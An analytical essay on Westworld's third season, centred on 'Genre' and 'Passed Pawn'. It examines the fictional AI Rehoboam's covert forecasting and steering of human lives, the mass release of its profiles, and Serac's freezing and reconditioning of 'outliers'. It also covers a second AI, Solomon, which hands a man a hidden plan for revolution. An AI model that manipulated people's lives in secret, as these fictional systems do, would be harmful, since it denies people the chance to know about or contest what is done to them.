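# Westworld's "Passed Pawn" and the Release of Rehoboam's Predictions About Individual Lives

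## How Rehoboam predicts and steers people's lives

Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created the American science-fiction series *Westworld* for HBO, which first aired it in 2016. Its premise comes from Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. Rich guests pay to enter a theme park in the style of the old American West, where androids called hosts play the townspeople. *These Violent Delights* (emshort, 2016) explains that the guests come mainly to misbehave. They assault and kill hosts inside storylines that designers have written in advance. A host can improvise a little when a guest interferes, but soon returns to its loop, the scripted routine it repeats. According to SF Encyclopedia, when a guest destroys a host, technicians in underground laboratories rebuild it, edit its memory and return it to its role as if for the first time. Over the first two seasons, some hosts begin to remember,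 and they revolt.

The third season, which HBO broadcast in eight episodes between 15 March and 3 May 2020, moves the story outside the park. The Ringer (2020) dates the action to 2053, while TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Creators Give Us Insight Into Incite and Dolores’ Plans* dates it to 2058. A data company called Incite owns Rehoboam, an AI that predicts the course of nearly everyone's life and then steers people along it. The season also uses the word "loop" for these human lives.

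The story centers on four characters. Dolores Abernathy, the host who leads the revolt, wants to bring Incite down. She has escaped from the park with several control units, the small removable devices that hold hosts' minds. Caleb Nichols is a human and former soldier who works in construction and takes criminal jobs through a phone app called Rico. Engerraund Serac, secretly the richest man on Earth, built Rehoboam with his brother and now controls it. Maeve Millay is another host. Serac offers to reunite her with her daughter if she stops Dolores.

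In episode 5, "Genre", Dolores has Incite's files sent to the people they describe. Episode 7, "Passed Pawn", shows what the system does to people it cannot predict. Summaries often put the season's central event, the release of the files, in the wrong episode.

### From data to correction

The second season had already given a reason why such a machine might work. Delos, the company that owns the park, was trying to copy human minds into host bodies, but the copies kept failing. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3*, Delos had made its models too complicated because people were simpler than the company had assumed. If a fairly short program can reproduce a person, another company with enough records might be able to predict what that person will do next.

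Dolores tells Caleb in episode 3 that Incite's founders fed Rehoboam everyone's raw data, and SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3* notes that they did so before there were privacy laws to stop them. The data cover purchases, job searches, medical visits, romantic choices, calls and texts. Rehoboam uses them to build a model of each person, and together the models make up what Dolores calls a "mirror world". Each person's Incite profile contains character assessments, forecasts and a list of restrictions.

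According to the Westworld Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, an early build of Rehoboam showed promise in 2039 by using historical data to predict the events of the preceding few decades. The Serac brothers then won over their financier, Liam Dempsey Sr., by predicting the stock market, as Kotaku Australia recounts. Rehoboam went on to forecast individual lives, including how each person would probably die, and it revises these forecasts as events unfold. When hired men hunt Caleb in episode 3, Dolores's ally at Incite tells her that the system has already lowered its estimate of his life expectancy.

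Rehoboam uses its forecasts to steer people into jobs and to help determine who may marry and have children. It can also send troublesome people into dangerous work. Serac says in episode 5 that he uses war as a "wood-chipper" for some of the people Rehoboam cannot control, whom he calls outliers. The official version, which Caleb repeats to a friend in the first episode, is that society is a meritocracy and the system picks the right people for the right jobs. Until the profiles are released, the people affected don't know they are being steered, and a man who fails to get a job assumes that somebody else was better.

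Rehoboam then watches for anyone who leaves the expected course. Captions between scenes, which Den of Geek takes to be the system's internal reports, include the terms "divergences", "anomalies" and "elevated scrutiny". Barría-Rodríguez (2021), in *Westworld y el canon conservador*, describes the matching image on Serac's wristwatch, a ring like an eclipse that is smooth while the world is in balance and broken when disorder spreads.

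Correction can target a single car or a whole country. In episode 5, Dolores and Caleb are fleeing in a driverless car with their captive, Liam Dempsey Jr., the financier's son and Incite's public face. An alert like those police issue for abducted children goes out for the car, which pulls over by itself and leaves them exposed to Serac's gunmen. In the same episode, Serac tells the president of Brazil to curb a violent regional movement, threatening to devalue the currency and remove him from office if he doesn't.

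The writers never explain how Rehoboam turns a person's records into a forecast of death, how often such forecasts fail, or how a forecast reaches the employer who rejects an applicant. Kotaku Australia found another hole in the story of the elder Dempsey, who turns against the project and is then murdered by Serac. Dempsey felt safe with Serac because Rehoboam had indicated that Serac would not harm him. Serac explains that people have brief moments of freedom, a "bubble of agency", in which something unforeseen can happen. But a system that missed the murder of its own financier could miss other large events too, and viewers never learn how many.

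Kotaku Australia also wondered why Serac is so eager to get Delos's records on its park guests if Incite's own data are already good enough to run the world. The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* (2020) asked where all the national governments were while a single company gained this much power within a few decades. The Brazilian scene is a partial answer at best, since it shows that Serac can already bully a government but not how he gained that power.

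### Caleb's file

The season shows one profile in detail two episodes before the release. In episode 3, "The Absence of Field", Dolores rescues Caleb from two men who are about to kill him and takes him to a diner he visits on the same day each year. She orders his usual meal, down to the number of cherries in the milkshake. Then she hands him a transcript of something he said to a waitress there when he was eight, on the day his mother left him. Some months later, his mother entered an institution to be treated for schizophrenia.

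His adult life has gone badly too. According to the Westworld Wiki, he joined the army in 2042, lost his closest friend, Francis, and came home with a head injury. In "Passed Pawn," his memories of the war turn out to be unreliable. He now does construction work alongside a robot and commits crimes through Rico, partly to pay for his mother's care. According to The Daily Dot, when he applies for a better job, a non-human voice tells him that his application is strong but he is not a good fit, and doesn't suggest what he could improve.

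On a pier, Dolores shows Caleb that Rehoboam forecasts he will kill himself at that spot in 10 to 12 years. The forecast draws on factors including his depression, his mother's illness and his knowledge of firearms, and it is the reason for the restrictions on his life. His profile recommends against marriage and, according to Elite Daily and CBR, withholds approval for children. The only work open to him is manual labour or a job that involves carrying a gun, despite the suicide forecast.

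In the Daily Dot's reading, Rehoboam treats training as an investment, and a man who will be dead in a decade is not worth it. Caleb's death isn't fixed, though, and the refusals could help cause it. Each would make some sense if his death were certain. Den of Geek mentions that Caleb is unmarried when explaining why the forecast looks plausible. The same profile that advises against his marrying can thus count his being single as a sign of risk.

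This is a self-fulfilling forecast, one that helps to cause the event it predicts. An example with invented numbers shows why such a forecast can look excellent to the people who run it. Suppose that out of 1,000 people with profiles like Caleb's, 100 will die early if employers hire them on their merits, but 300 will die early if employers turn them all away, because poverty and isolation make their troubles worse. Suppose also that employers reject anyone whose forecast risk is above 20 per cent.

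If the system forecasts a 30 per cent risk of early death for a group of 1,000 people, employers see the figure and reject them all. 300 people then die early, so the forecast is exactly right, but 200 of them would have lived if the employers had hired them. If the system instead forecasts 10 per cent for the same group, employers hire them, 100 die early, and this forecast is exactly right as well.

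More generally, let *p* be the forecast and *r*(*p*) the risk after employers have acted on it. A forecast is accurate when *r*(*p*) = *p*. In the example, *r*(*p*) is 0.1 for every forecast up to 0.2 and 0.3 for every forecast above it, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 are both accurate. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would never show that one of them caused 200 extra deaths. Somebody would have to hire a random share of the people the system marks for rejection and compare their outcomes with those of the people who stay rejected, which nobody at Incite is shown trying.

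Caleb's case fits the pattern only partly. He is alive, so his forecast remains untested, and some of his risk comes from events Incite did not cause, such as the day at the diner. The Daily Dot suspects that a man like him might have been fine a few decades earlier, which is plausible but unproven. Dolores is also recruiting him when she shows him the file, so she has good reason to put the matter starkly. "It's about who they'll let you become," she tells him. Still, the episode supports her main point. The refusals keep Caleb in work he hates and push him towards crime, and he had no chance to dispute a judgement he did not know about.

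Rehoboam's influence on its own results is deliberate. CBR describes the system as manipulating luck to hold people to their paths. When a forecaster also controls the outcome, the forecast is partly a plan, and its success may be better evidence of the forecaster's power than of any insight into the person.

### Serac's case for the system

Serac regards steering people's lives as Rehoboam's whole purpose. He grew up in Paris and as a boy saw a nuclear explosion destroy it. According to CBR, an HBO trailer had already dated the explosion to 9 October 2025 and listed it as a "Thermonuclear Incident". Serac and his brother Jean-Mi survived. Serac says in episode 5 that they concluded humanity was heading for extinction and no god existed to prevent it, so they would have to build one.

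Serac makes the same argument to Maeve in episode 2. He tells her that human beings have mostly been a miserable band of thugs who stumble from one catastrophe to the next, and that their history reads like the ravings of a lunatic. In a line Smail reports in a recap for Bustle, he says that history now has an author, which he credits to Rehoboam. He says the method worked for a time, and that he and his brother could plan human affairs years ahead. Barría-Rodríguez lists war, extreme poverty and ecological collapse among the evils the system is meant to contain.

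Serac also justifies the secrecy, telling Dempsey that humanity dies out in every scenario in which the public learns what Rehoboam does. If he is right, a blocked career or a discouraged marriage matters little compared with the survival of the species, and even Caleb might accept the trade-off if someone explained it to him. Serac did not make up the danger, since Paris has been destroyed in the story.

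Serac's claim that people cannot survive without Rehoboam, or survive learning about it, is the weakest part of his case because it rests on Rehoboam's own projections, which no outsider can check. As in the invented example above, a system that acts on its forecasts can build a good record without any evidence that the alternatives were worse. Serac also decides whose lives to restrict without asking anyone to agree to the bargain, and the people he restricts cannot object.

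### What the creators had in mind

At San Diego Comic-Con, before the season aired, Jonathan Nolan named "algorithmic determinism" as one of its big themes. He explained the idea with an ordinary example, Netflix, where software tracks what people watch and recommends what to watch next. "Just picture that applied to every part of your whole life," he said, as quoted in The Playlist's *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3*.

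In Entertainment Weekly's interview *Westworld showrunner*, he went further and agreed that prediction and behaviour form a feedback loop. He argued that the few television channels of his childhood exposed viewers to ideas they would not have chosen, whereas a service that offers only more of what someone first liked keeps narrowing that person's world. He also conceded that these systems don't work very well yet, which is why people aren't terrified of them. He worried that better ones might engineer free will out of the human race, if humans ever had it.

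The comparison describes the loop but understates what Incite does. A viewer can ignore a recommendation and search for something else, but Caleb has no way around the employers and institutions that reject him because of his profile.

In an HBO feature quoted by Den of Geek, Joy stressed that social media, location tracking, phone calls and emails already leave "a digital trail for each of us". Nolan added that the season imagines 30 more years on the same path. His tone had changed since 2018, when he called the series a flight of fancy and a parable in WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* and said he did not expect AI to develop as it does in the show. At Comic-Con, he said that the third season drops metaphor and deals with the world as it is.

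Nolan has said that the idea for Rehoboam came from John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar*, rather than from the Bible. In the novel, a corporation runs an AI that exerts control over people's lives. Brunner named this computer Shalmaneser, after an Assyrian king, and placed it in the corporation's open lobby. Nolan borrowed the idea of naming computers after kings and put Rehoboam in a lobby too. Viewers had looked to the Bible for a meaning because the biblical Rehoboam was a king, the son of Solomon.

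In January 2020, two months before the premiere, HBO invited journalists and online personalities to a dinner in the name of the fictional company Incite, held during the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas. More than 200 guests attended, according to the campaign's award entry at Love the Work (2020). The registration form asked whether guests were anxious about the future and invited them to enter their social media handles. Actors mingled with the diners, as GamesBeat describes, and those playing Incite's staff recited personal details back to them. They knew that the writer for Input had recently changed jobs and travelled to France and Italy. A Deadline reporter, whose account Den of Geek reprints, heard them discuss the families and children of the online celebrities at the table. The guests had made most of this information public themselves, but it was still uncomfortable to hear.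 In Tom's Guide's *HBO’s Westworld dinner at CES 2020 teased a future without free will*, a guest who had never watched an episode describes deciding before dessert to delete every social media account.

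## The release of everyone's predictions

At the start of "Genre", which HBO broadcast on 12 April 2020, Dolores and Caleb have just kidnapped Liam Dempsey Jr. Dolores wants his private key, which gives access to Rehoboam. Liam hands it over only when Serac's gunmen corner their driverless car. Dolores then uses the key to take control of the car, and they escape.

Somebody has to use the key at "The Node", inside Incite's Los Angeles headquarters, to reach the profiles. Liam warns his captors that they would need to be in two places at once, according to Signal Horizon's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5, Genre, Recap and Review*. Dolores can do this because, as Episode 4 revealed, she has put copies of her mind into replicas of other people, including Martin Connells, a security chief at Incite. Martin is already at the headquarters with a prisoner, another host named Bernard Lowe.

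Martin first retrieves the file on Serac and sends it to Dolores. It includes records of Serac's memories, which viewers see as flashbacks. Dolores, by now on a subway train with Caleb and Liam, then tells Martin to send each person's profile to their phone. Stamp's *Westworld episode 5 season 3 recap* points out that at first she seems to have sent the profiles only to the passengers around her. When Liam blames her for ruining the lives of the people in the station, she tells him that she has sent them to everyone in the world. Martin later blows himself up at the headquarters, killing several of Serac's people.

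### Who decides

Culturess' *Westworld season 3 episode 5 review* describes Caleb as "so insistent" that Dolores send the files, and raises the possibility that this is partly due to the drug genre. Liam has injected him with it, and it makes him experience the world as a series of films. The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Recap* calls the release Dolores's master plan.

On the train, Liam warns that letting people see their data would cause chaos. Ash and Giggles, two criminals Caleb knows through Rico, ask for theirs anyway, and Liam reads them bleak forecasts about themselves and their families. He then argues that society is built on hope. Caleb calls it false hope and tells a story from the army about trapping rats in a drum of water. In shallow water the rats drowned at once, but in deeper water they struggled for hours because they thought they could climb out. Caleb tells Liam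 he would rather live in chaos than in a world Liam controls.

Caleb argues for the release, but Dolores plans it and gives the order. By the end of the episode, he is no longer sure it was right. Dolores tells him that people have a right to know, and reminds him that he had wanted to know too. "Well, maybe I'm not like other people," he replies, as quoted in Doux Reviews' *Westworld* (2020).

Dolores had saved Caleb's life before she told him about his file, and she stayed with him while he took it in. Everyone else learns about theirs from a message on a phone. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review* contrasts this with ordinary good manners, since people ask you to sit down before they give you terrible news and don't shout it across a crowded subway.

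### On the train and in the streets

The passengers learn how they will probably die and whether the system allows them to have children. Their files also cover depression, a tendency to Alzheimer's disease and whether they are good parents. One man discovers that his colleagues consider him "loud" and "flaky", The Ringer reports. A mother reads that her young daughter will probably kill herself in five to eight years.

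The mother's case shows that parents, at least, receive their children's files. It is also the hardest case to judge. Thomas (2020), in *Westworld 3.05 Review*, argues that the girl now at least has a chance, since her mother can try to help her. But the mother also has to live for years with a forecast she can't check, and neither "Genre" nor the next episode returns to the family.

When Dolores and the others leave the subway, people are fighting, smashing windows and setting cars on fire. Caleb, still drugged, asks what genre this is, and Giggles tells him it is reality. Liam says people have already returned to their "base selves". Doux Reviews suggests instead that they may have realised something was running their lives and are rebelling to prove they have a choice. We see too little of the street to tell which explanation is right, and the crowd could easily include both looters and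 rebels.

The group takes Liam to the pier where Rehoboam predicts Caleb will die. With Martin dead, they no longer need Liam. He turns on them, saying that they are the prison, not the system. He complains that society can neither fix people like them nor get rid of them, which Kotaku Australia takes as an honest statement of how the very rich see the poor and the sick. Ash shoots him and tells him that she has a choice after all. As he dies, he tells Caleb, "You did it," which neither Caleb nor the audience yet understands.

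The killing is poor proof of Ash's freedom, though she intends it that way. She was already a criminal for hire, and a system that rated her poorly would probably have predicted that she would shoot a hostage.

### The psychiatrist

Episode 6, "Decoherence", shows more of the effects. Barría-Rodríguez lists mass suicides, looting, vandalism, killings and falling stock markets, most of which appear in one short scene. Telltale TV's *Westworld Review* (2020) found the breakdown too small for such an enormous leak. Culturess' *Westworld season 3 episode 6 review* (2020) noted that much of it happens at a distance and that nobody explains the bullet holes in windows.

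The one detailed case takes place in a psychiatric hospital. A patient named William, a rich former park guest who tormented Dolores for decades, is talking to his psychiatrist when she gets a phone alert that her profile is ready. According to Westworld Wiki's *Decoherence*, Rehoboam forecasts that she will lose her licence within two years and rates her as at risk of opioid addiction and affairs with patients. Her husband has also sent a message saying that he has taken their children and doesn't want her to contact them. She apologises to William and leaves, and he later sees through her office window that she is killing herself.

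The forecast is about things she might never have done, but her husband treats it as a reason to take the children away. She loses her family before she can prove it wrong. It is unclear how he learned of the forecast. The wiki describes her profile as public, but in "Genre" Dolores has the files sent to the people they describe.

The hospital is also in disorder. A technician complains that half the staff have disappeared. Those who remain strap William into a virtual-reality treatment and leave him there, apparently for days, so the leak harms him even though his own file played no part.

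Not everyone looks at their profile. Jake, the former partner of the Delos executive Charlotte Hale, hasn't opened his because he thinks the future is his family's choice and not a machine's. He tells this to another of Dolores's copies, who has taken Charlotte's place, and it moves her. His decision also complicates Den of Geek's complaint that people no longer have a choice about seeing their fate, since he can leave his own file closed. But he can't stop an employer or a neighbour from acting on theirs.

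Serac uses the disorder to his advantage. His men murder a Delos board member in broad daylight, and he assures Charlotte's double that the chaos will hide the murder. He then takes over Delos. At this stage Dolores has damaged Serac's order but not destroyed it. Barría-Rodríguez notes that the ring on Serac's watch, which broke up after the leak, moves back towards balance after the takeover.

### A right to know

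Dolores and Serac speak for the first time at the end of "Genre", when he appears to her as a hologram at an airfield. She tells him that his god can't protect him or his people. He answers that he would sacrifice much more to protect his kind, and that he can change humanity's flaws. "Like you changed your brother?" she asks. Serac has locked up his brother and others because Rehoboam can't predict them. She says it is time for everyone to wake up.

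Dolores argues that people are entitled to know what others are doing to them. Serac's answer, which he gave Liam's father years earlier, is that humanity dies out in every projection in which the public finds out. Kotaku Australia concluded that if Serac is right, Dolores has already doomed everyone, and it is hard to see what the two have left to fight over.

A few days of riots can't show whether he is right, because a society can recover from terrible disorder. Doux Reviews also suggests that Serac's attempts to control people may be turning them against the world he built. If so, some of the anger that makes disclosure dangerous comes from the years of secrecy before it.

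Dolores's argument also has a gap. A right to know what Incite has done to you, such as the jobs it blocked and the marriage it advised against, doesn't obviously include a right to know your colleagues' opinions of you or the likely cause of your death. She could have published the restrictions and let people ask for the rest. Hypable called the release necessary but "unimaginably cruel", because people live partly by a story about who they may become, and Dolores replaced it with an impersonal one. Hypable also doubted that she had acted out of kindness.

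### Exposure, forecasts and bad news

A leak like this can expose secret control, so that a man who thought he was unlucky learns that a machine kept him out of work. It can also change what people do by telling them what the machine predicts. And it can hurt them, as any bad news might, even if nobody had ever controlled their lives.

The episodes show the hurt most clearly. The people on the train react to illness, death and insults, and the psychiatrist to the ruin of her career and family. Exposure comes up mostly in dialogue, as when Bernard says that Dolores is sending people "off their loops". "Decoherence" has one good visual hint of it, when street artists spray-paint a maze on a wall. In the first season the maze stood for the hosts' path to consciousness, and The Ringer's *Whose Side Is Charlotte on?* (2020) reads the graffiti as a sign that humans are now making the same discovery.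 But neither episode shows anyone using a file to fight a rejected job application or a discouraged marriage, which exposure ought to make possible.

Publishing an accurate forecast can make it wrong. In the earlier invented example, employers reject 1,000 people with a forecast 30 per cent risk of early death, and 300 of them die early, so the forecast is exactly right while it stays secret. If the 1,000 people read it, enough of them might get help that only 200 die early, or more of them might despair and 400 die early.

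The earlier condition for accuracy, *r*(*p*) = *p*, still applies, but *r*(*p*) now has to include the reactions of people who read their own forecasts as well as those of employers. Rehoboam's forecasts assumed secrecy, so they are out of date once Dolores sends them, and there is no particular reason for them to meet the condition. The psychiatrist won't lose her licence in two years, because she is dead. The girl on the train might live, because reading her forecast could help her avoid it.

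### Where is the good news?

Abigail Nussbaum argues in Wrong Questions' *Deus Ex* that if Rehoboam gives the best lives to the people it rates most highly, successful people should learn only good things from their profiles. By leaving these people out, Nussbaum argues, the show's writers avoid asking whether the system is any less fair than one that favours people with rich parents or the right skin colour. The psychiatrist makes the problem worse, because nobody asks how someone with her profile got into medical school.

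The A.V. Club's *Death and explosions and self-flagellation on a disconnected Westworld* also asked whether all the profiles were bad, and The Ringer asked whether anyone in the world had received a positive one. According to Kotaku Australia, every file in the subway scene is tragic except that of a man whose friends insult him behind his back.

Barría-Rodríguez states that the "productive half" of humanity received no bad news. He cites "Passed Pawn" and the finale but doesn't point to a specific scene or line. Nothing in "Genre" or "Decoherence" supports a figure of half, and neither episode shows anyone happy with their profile. His claim is a reasonable guess about how such a society would have to work.

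Part of the objection can be answered. Everyone dies, so even a very successful person may find an unpleasant forecast in the file, and someone with a fine career may have a child who is expected to do poorly. Rehoboam also revises its forecasts, so the psychiatrist may have looked safer when she was a student. But this doesn't explain the contrast with Caleb, to whom the system denies opportunities because of what it predicts for him a decade from now. By that standard, it should have flagged her as a risk long before the last two years of her career. And if millions of people did get good news, they would have a strong reason to defend the system, and the conflict would be very different from the one on screen.

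Nussbaum also notes that the riot violence eventually turns out to include operations that Dolores paid for and directed as cover for her attempts to reach Rehoboam. This weakens Serac's case, since he can't blame the truth for violence she arranged, and it weakens the idea that people who learn the truth rise up on their own. The psychiatrist's death is better evidence of the files' effect, because the forecast and her husband's message are enough to explain it.

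### How reviewers took it

"Genre" split the critics. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 13 of 19 reviews (68 per cent) were favourable. Thomas gave the episode nine out of ten and admired the writers for making such a drastic change to their world. He observed that many stories end when the hero reveals the truth, as if that fixed everything, whereas *Westworld* shows the mess that follows. He called the leak "an anarchist's solution" and distrusted Dolores's motives, but he was reluctant to call her wrong.

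Those who disliked the episode mostly thought the leak failed as drama. The A.V. Club's *Westworld spends some time with the man behind the machine* complained that strangers get links telling them a computer thinks badly of them, and then go wild. TV Insider's *'Westworld' Misses a Big Opportunity in an Info-Heavy Episode 5 (RECAP)* blamed this on the lack of human characters. Viewers knew the hopes and struggles of many hosts who broke out of their loops, but apart from Caleb they hardly knew any of the people Dolores was freeing. Preston (2020), in *I Think Maybe I Just Hate 'Westworld' Now*, couldn't tell whether Dolores had come to care about humanity or was freeing people so that they would destroy themselves.

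## What "Passed Pawn" reveals about people the system cannot predict

HBO broadcast "Passed Pawn", the seventh of the season's eight episodes, on 26 April 2020, two weeks after "Genre". Gina Atwater wrote it and Helen Shaver directed it. Incite's profiles have already been released and the streets are still violent, but the episode focuses on people whose behavior the system never reliably predicted.

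The title is a chess term for a pawn with no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the files beside it. Only other pieces can stop it from reaching the far side of the board, where it becomes a stronger piece, almost always a queen. Den of Geek identifies the pawn as Caleb, an ordinary man about to become important. The image also suits him in a less flattering way, because the player still controls the pawn after it becomes a queen.

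### Solomon's account

Dolores takes Caleb to an Incite facility in the desert of Sonora, Mexico, which she found through William, the patient in the psychiatric hospital. According to Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ unveils Dolores’ master plan*, Charlotte's double had planted a virus in William's blood, and it got into the hospital's computers when staff logged a sample. Dolores kills the facility's guards, and she and Caleb find Solomon, the AI that the Serac brothers built before Rehoboam. It still works, but Serac has confined it to the facility.

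Barría-Rodríguez reproduces a speech from "Genre" in which Serac admits that the world still broke down in every projection. Serac blamed the outliers and realised that his brother Jean-Mi was one of them.

In "Passed Pawn", Dolores says that Solomon ran so many projections that it developed anomalies. Jean-Mi had schizophrenia, and she thinks Solomon took on some of his ways of thinking. Caleb calls Solomon an insane AI, though it behaves more calmly than anyone else there. When Dolores tells Solomon that they are alike because both have outlived their purpose, it calls the comparison "somewhat facile", according to Doux Reviews.

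Serac dealt with the people Rehoboam kept failing to predict by changing them rather than improving the model. An invented example shows how this can raise the system's measured accuracy. Suppose a system makes one forecast for each of 1,000 people. It is right about 95 per cent of the 900 ordinary people but only half of the 100 outliers, so its overall accuracy is 90.5 per cent. Serac then treats the outliers, which makes ten of them as predictable as everybody else, and locks up the other 90. The same model is now right about 95 per cent of the 910 people who remain.

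Serac would reply that he cares about more than the score, because one person who starts a revolt can upset the forecasts for thousands of others. In a recorded message, he calls outliers a "fatal flaw" that would have knocked the world off course. He may be right, but judging Rehoboam by how orderly the world looked would leave out the people Serac had removed to make it orderly. Dolores makes much the same point to Solomon, arguing that the world it helped to build works only with the outliers taken out.

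### Reconditioning and cold storage

Reconditioning looks like therapy. Staff strap the patient into a chair, fit him with goggles that show scenes, and have him retell the story of his past repeatedly until he believes the new version. William went through something similar in "Decoherence". Caleb learns from Solomon that he had the treatment too, at this facility, and was one of its first successes.

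It succeeds with only about one outlier in ten. Incite freezes the rest, stores them in boxes beneath the facility, and lists them as dead or missing. William learns from Bernard that he is officially dead and that the system counts him as an outlier. "I'm a bastion of society!" he objects, as quoted in Winter Is Coming's *The dark truth is revealed in Westworld 307, “Passed Pawn”* (2020).

William has a point, because he helped make this possible even though he didn't help pay for it. According to Signal Horizon's *Westworld, Season 3 Episode 7, Passed Pawn Recap and Review*, he sold Serac data that Serac wanted for reprogramming people. This may explain why Serac is so eager to get the rest of Delos's records when Incite can already forecast nearly everyone. Purchases and phone calls may be enough to predict an ordinary person, but reprogramming an outlier could require the much closer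 study that Delos made of its guests.

The Ringer's *The Host Revolution on ‘Westworld’ Will Be Led by a Human* raises the question of why Serac doesn't kill the people in the boxes, since the equipment looks expensive. A message he recorded for Jean-Mi, who is in one of the boxes, suggests that he hopes to cure them. The message, meant for Jean-Mi to hear on waking, congratulates him on being "a better version of yourself, rough edges rubbed smooth", but he has never woken up.

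Storage also keeps outliers from having children, which Solomon presents as a way of making the world better. This assumes that unpredictable parents have unpredictable children, but the episode offers no evidence that they do. Caleb's case suggests otherwise if, as Den of Geek believes, his time as a soldier made him an outlier. Keeping him from having children would not stop another war from doing the same to other soldiers.

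Caleb's status as an outlier also suggests another reason for the restrictions in his profile. Dolores had told him that they followed from his suicide forecast, but the refusal to approve him for children could equally follow from his being an outlier. The forecast itself is strange, because Rehoboam names the pier where an unpredictable man will die. The most likely explanation is that it describes Caleb after treatment, when he has become predictable again. If so, Rehoboam predicts that a lonely man who is one of the programme's first successes will kill himself in about a decade.

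### How Rico works

"Passed Pawn" reveals that the system runs Rico, the app Caleb uses to find criminal work, partly to limit crime and partly to catch outliers.

The system identifies someone to be taken off the streets and posts the kidnapping as a job on Rico. Whoever accepts the job delivers the victim and collects the money without needing to know who ordered it or what will happen next. Caleb and his army friend Francis, who were outliers themselves, did this work after they came home and were good at it. Serac therefore needed no secret police to round people up, and he could post a job targeting any hunter who became a nuisance.

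Winter Is Coming argues that Serac contradicts himself by saying that society can't function with people like Caleb in it while relying on Caleb to keep it functioning. The objection is a good one. Serac might reply that the hunters are a temporary measure, to be frozen once they have caught everyone else, but new outliers keep appearing.

Serac could also use his method of making unpredictable people disappear on people who were merely inconvenient. Whitman, the last man Caleb and Francis kidnapped, ran the company that makes limbics, the drugs soldiers take to dull their feelings. The system targeted him because he had been asking too many questions about how Incite used the drugs, and nothing about him seems especially hard to predict.

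The Ringer also asked whether Ash and Giggles, Caleb's partners from Rico, might be reconditioned outliers who don't know it. The episode doesn't resolve this, and the two would have no way of finding out.

### Caleb's two pasts

As Caleb remembers it, he and Francis fight in Crimea during a Russian civil war, marking insurgents for airstrikes. The insurgents track their unit and kill everyone except Caleb and Francis, who capture the insurgents' leader and hold him in a warehouse while they wait for a team to collect them. The team never comes, and Francis dies when insurgents attack.

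The first part of this is true. Caleb did serve in Crimea, and he and Francis survived the strike. But the army discharged them and they went home, where Incite put them to work through Rico. The prisoner in the warehouse was Whitman, and the people who failed to collect him were the clients who had ordered the kidnapping.

While they wait, Whitman tells Caleb what happens to the people he catches. He warns that the system is always listening and will now try to get rid of the witnesses. He says it will offer money to whichever of the two friends has more to lose, probably Francis. Whitman offers Caleb three million to kill Francis first and let Whitman go, but Caleb doesn't take it.

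Then Francis gets a message on his phone. Caleb asks him how much they are offering, and Francis answers, "Enough." Rico has also sent Caleb an offer for Francis. Francis draws his gun, but Caleb is faster. He kills his friend and then shoots Whitman. Serac's facility later rewrites Caleb's memory so that insurgents killed Francis, and sends Caleb back to the life he leads at the start of the season. Winter Is Coming and Firstpost's *Westworld Season 3, Episode 7 review* both count this as the second time the facility has reprogrammed him.

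This is presumably what Liam meant in "Genre" when he told Caleb, "You did it." The false memory keeps the warehouse, the prisoner and the dead friend, and changes only who these people were and who fired, which may be why it lasted. It also explained Caleb's grief in a way that would never lead him back to Incite.

Reviewers disagree about what the limbics did. According to TV Obsessive, the drugs made the two men believe they were still in the army, hunting insurgents. According to Doux Reviews, they mainly numbed the men to what they were doing. The conversation about money fits the second reading better, because soldiers who believed they were in Crimea would be very unlikely to discuss the price of a job on an app. If the second reading is right, Caleb knew at the time that he was kidnapping people for pay, even though he didn't know why anyone wanted them.

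The scene also complicates the idea that nobody can control an outlier. "Every human relationship can be adjusted with the right amount of money," Whitman says, as quoted in The Spool's *Westworld season 3 episode 7 recap*, and Francis proves him right. Caleb is harder to classify, because he turned down a fortune offered for betraying his friend, which the system might well not have predicted, but a few minutes later he did exactly what it needed.

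### Is Caleb free?

Dolores has come to Sonora for the strategy of revolution that Jean-Mi asked Solomon for before Serac locked him up. She wants Solomon to update it and adapt it for Caleb. She tells Caleb that he has always thought of himself as a follower. "Take whatever it gives you, and lead," she says, and goes outside to fight Maeve, whom Serac has sent to stop her.

Caleb, who has just remembered killing Francis, threatens to walk out. Solomon warns him that if he leaves before the strategy is ready, things won't turn out as he wants. Caleb stays, asks how to kill Serac and receives a drive with the strategy on it. Solomon starts to give him another warning but is cut off when Dolores, badly hurt, sets off an electromagnetic pulse that shuts down Solomon, Maeve and herself. As Caleb stands over her, a robotic voice says, "Hello, Caleb. I have some instructions for you."

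The Spool concluded that Caleb is just as programmed as before. A reader of The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* asked why a man told to stop being a pawn should begin by downloading orders from an insane AI. Den of Geek suspected that Dolores doesn't mind someone planning humanity's future, as long as it isn't Serac.

Dolores treats Caleb better than Serac did in one important way. Serac took his memories, which left him unable to object to what Incite had done. She gives them back, and by the end of the episode she can't stop him from throwing the drive away. But she also chooses when he learns the truth, and she asks him to lead a revolution minutes after he has learned the worst thing about himself. Jaworski suspects that she knew much of his history all along. Caleb also doesn't know what the strategy contains. A person can follow someone else's plan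 and still be free, but Caleb can't really agree to a plan he hasn't seen.

The pulse also shuts down the facility's power while the frozen outliers are still inside, which may kill them. If it does, Dolores has killed more of Serac's prisoners than she ever freed. The A.V. Club assumed that they were dead, while Uproxx had been looking forward to seeing Caleb wake them up. The episode never mentions them again.

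Bernard, who has found Caleb's file at the hospital, fears that Caleb will end the world. "Dolores was made with a poetic sensibility," he says. "She won't destroy humanity. He will." A man abused by other humans would make a fitting weapon for a host with the same grievance. But Bernard has little evidence, and TV Obsessive complained that he goes from a photograph of Caleb to predicting the end of the world in a couple of sentences.

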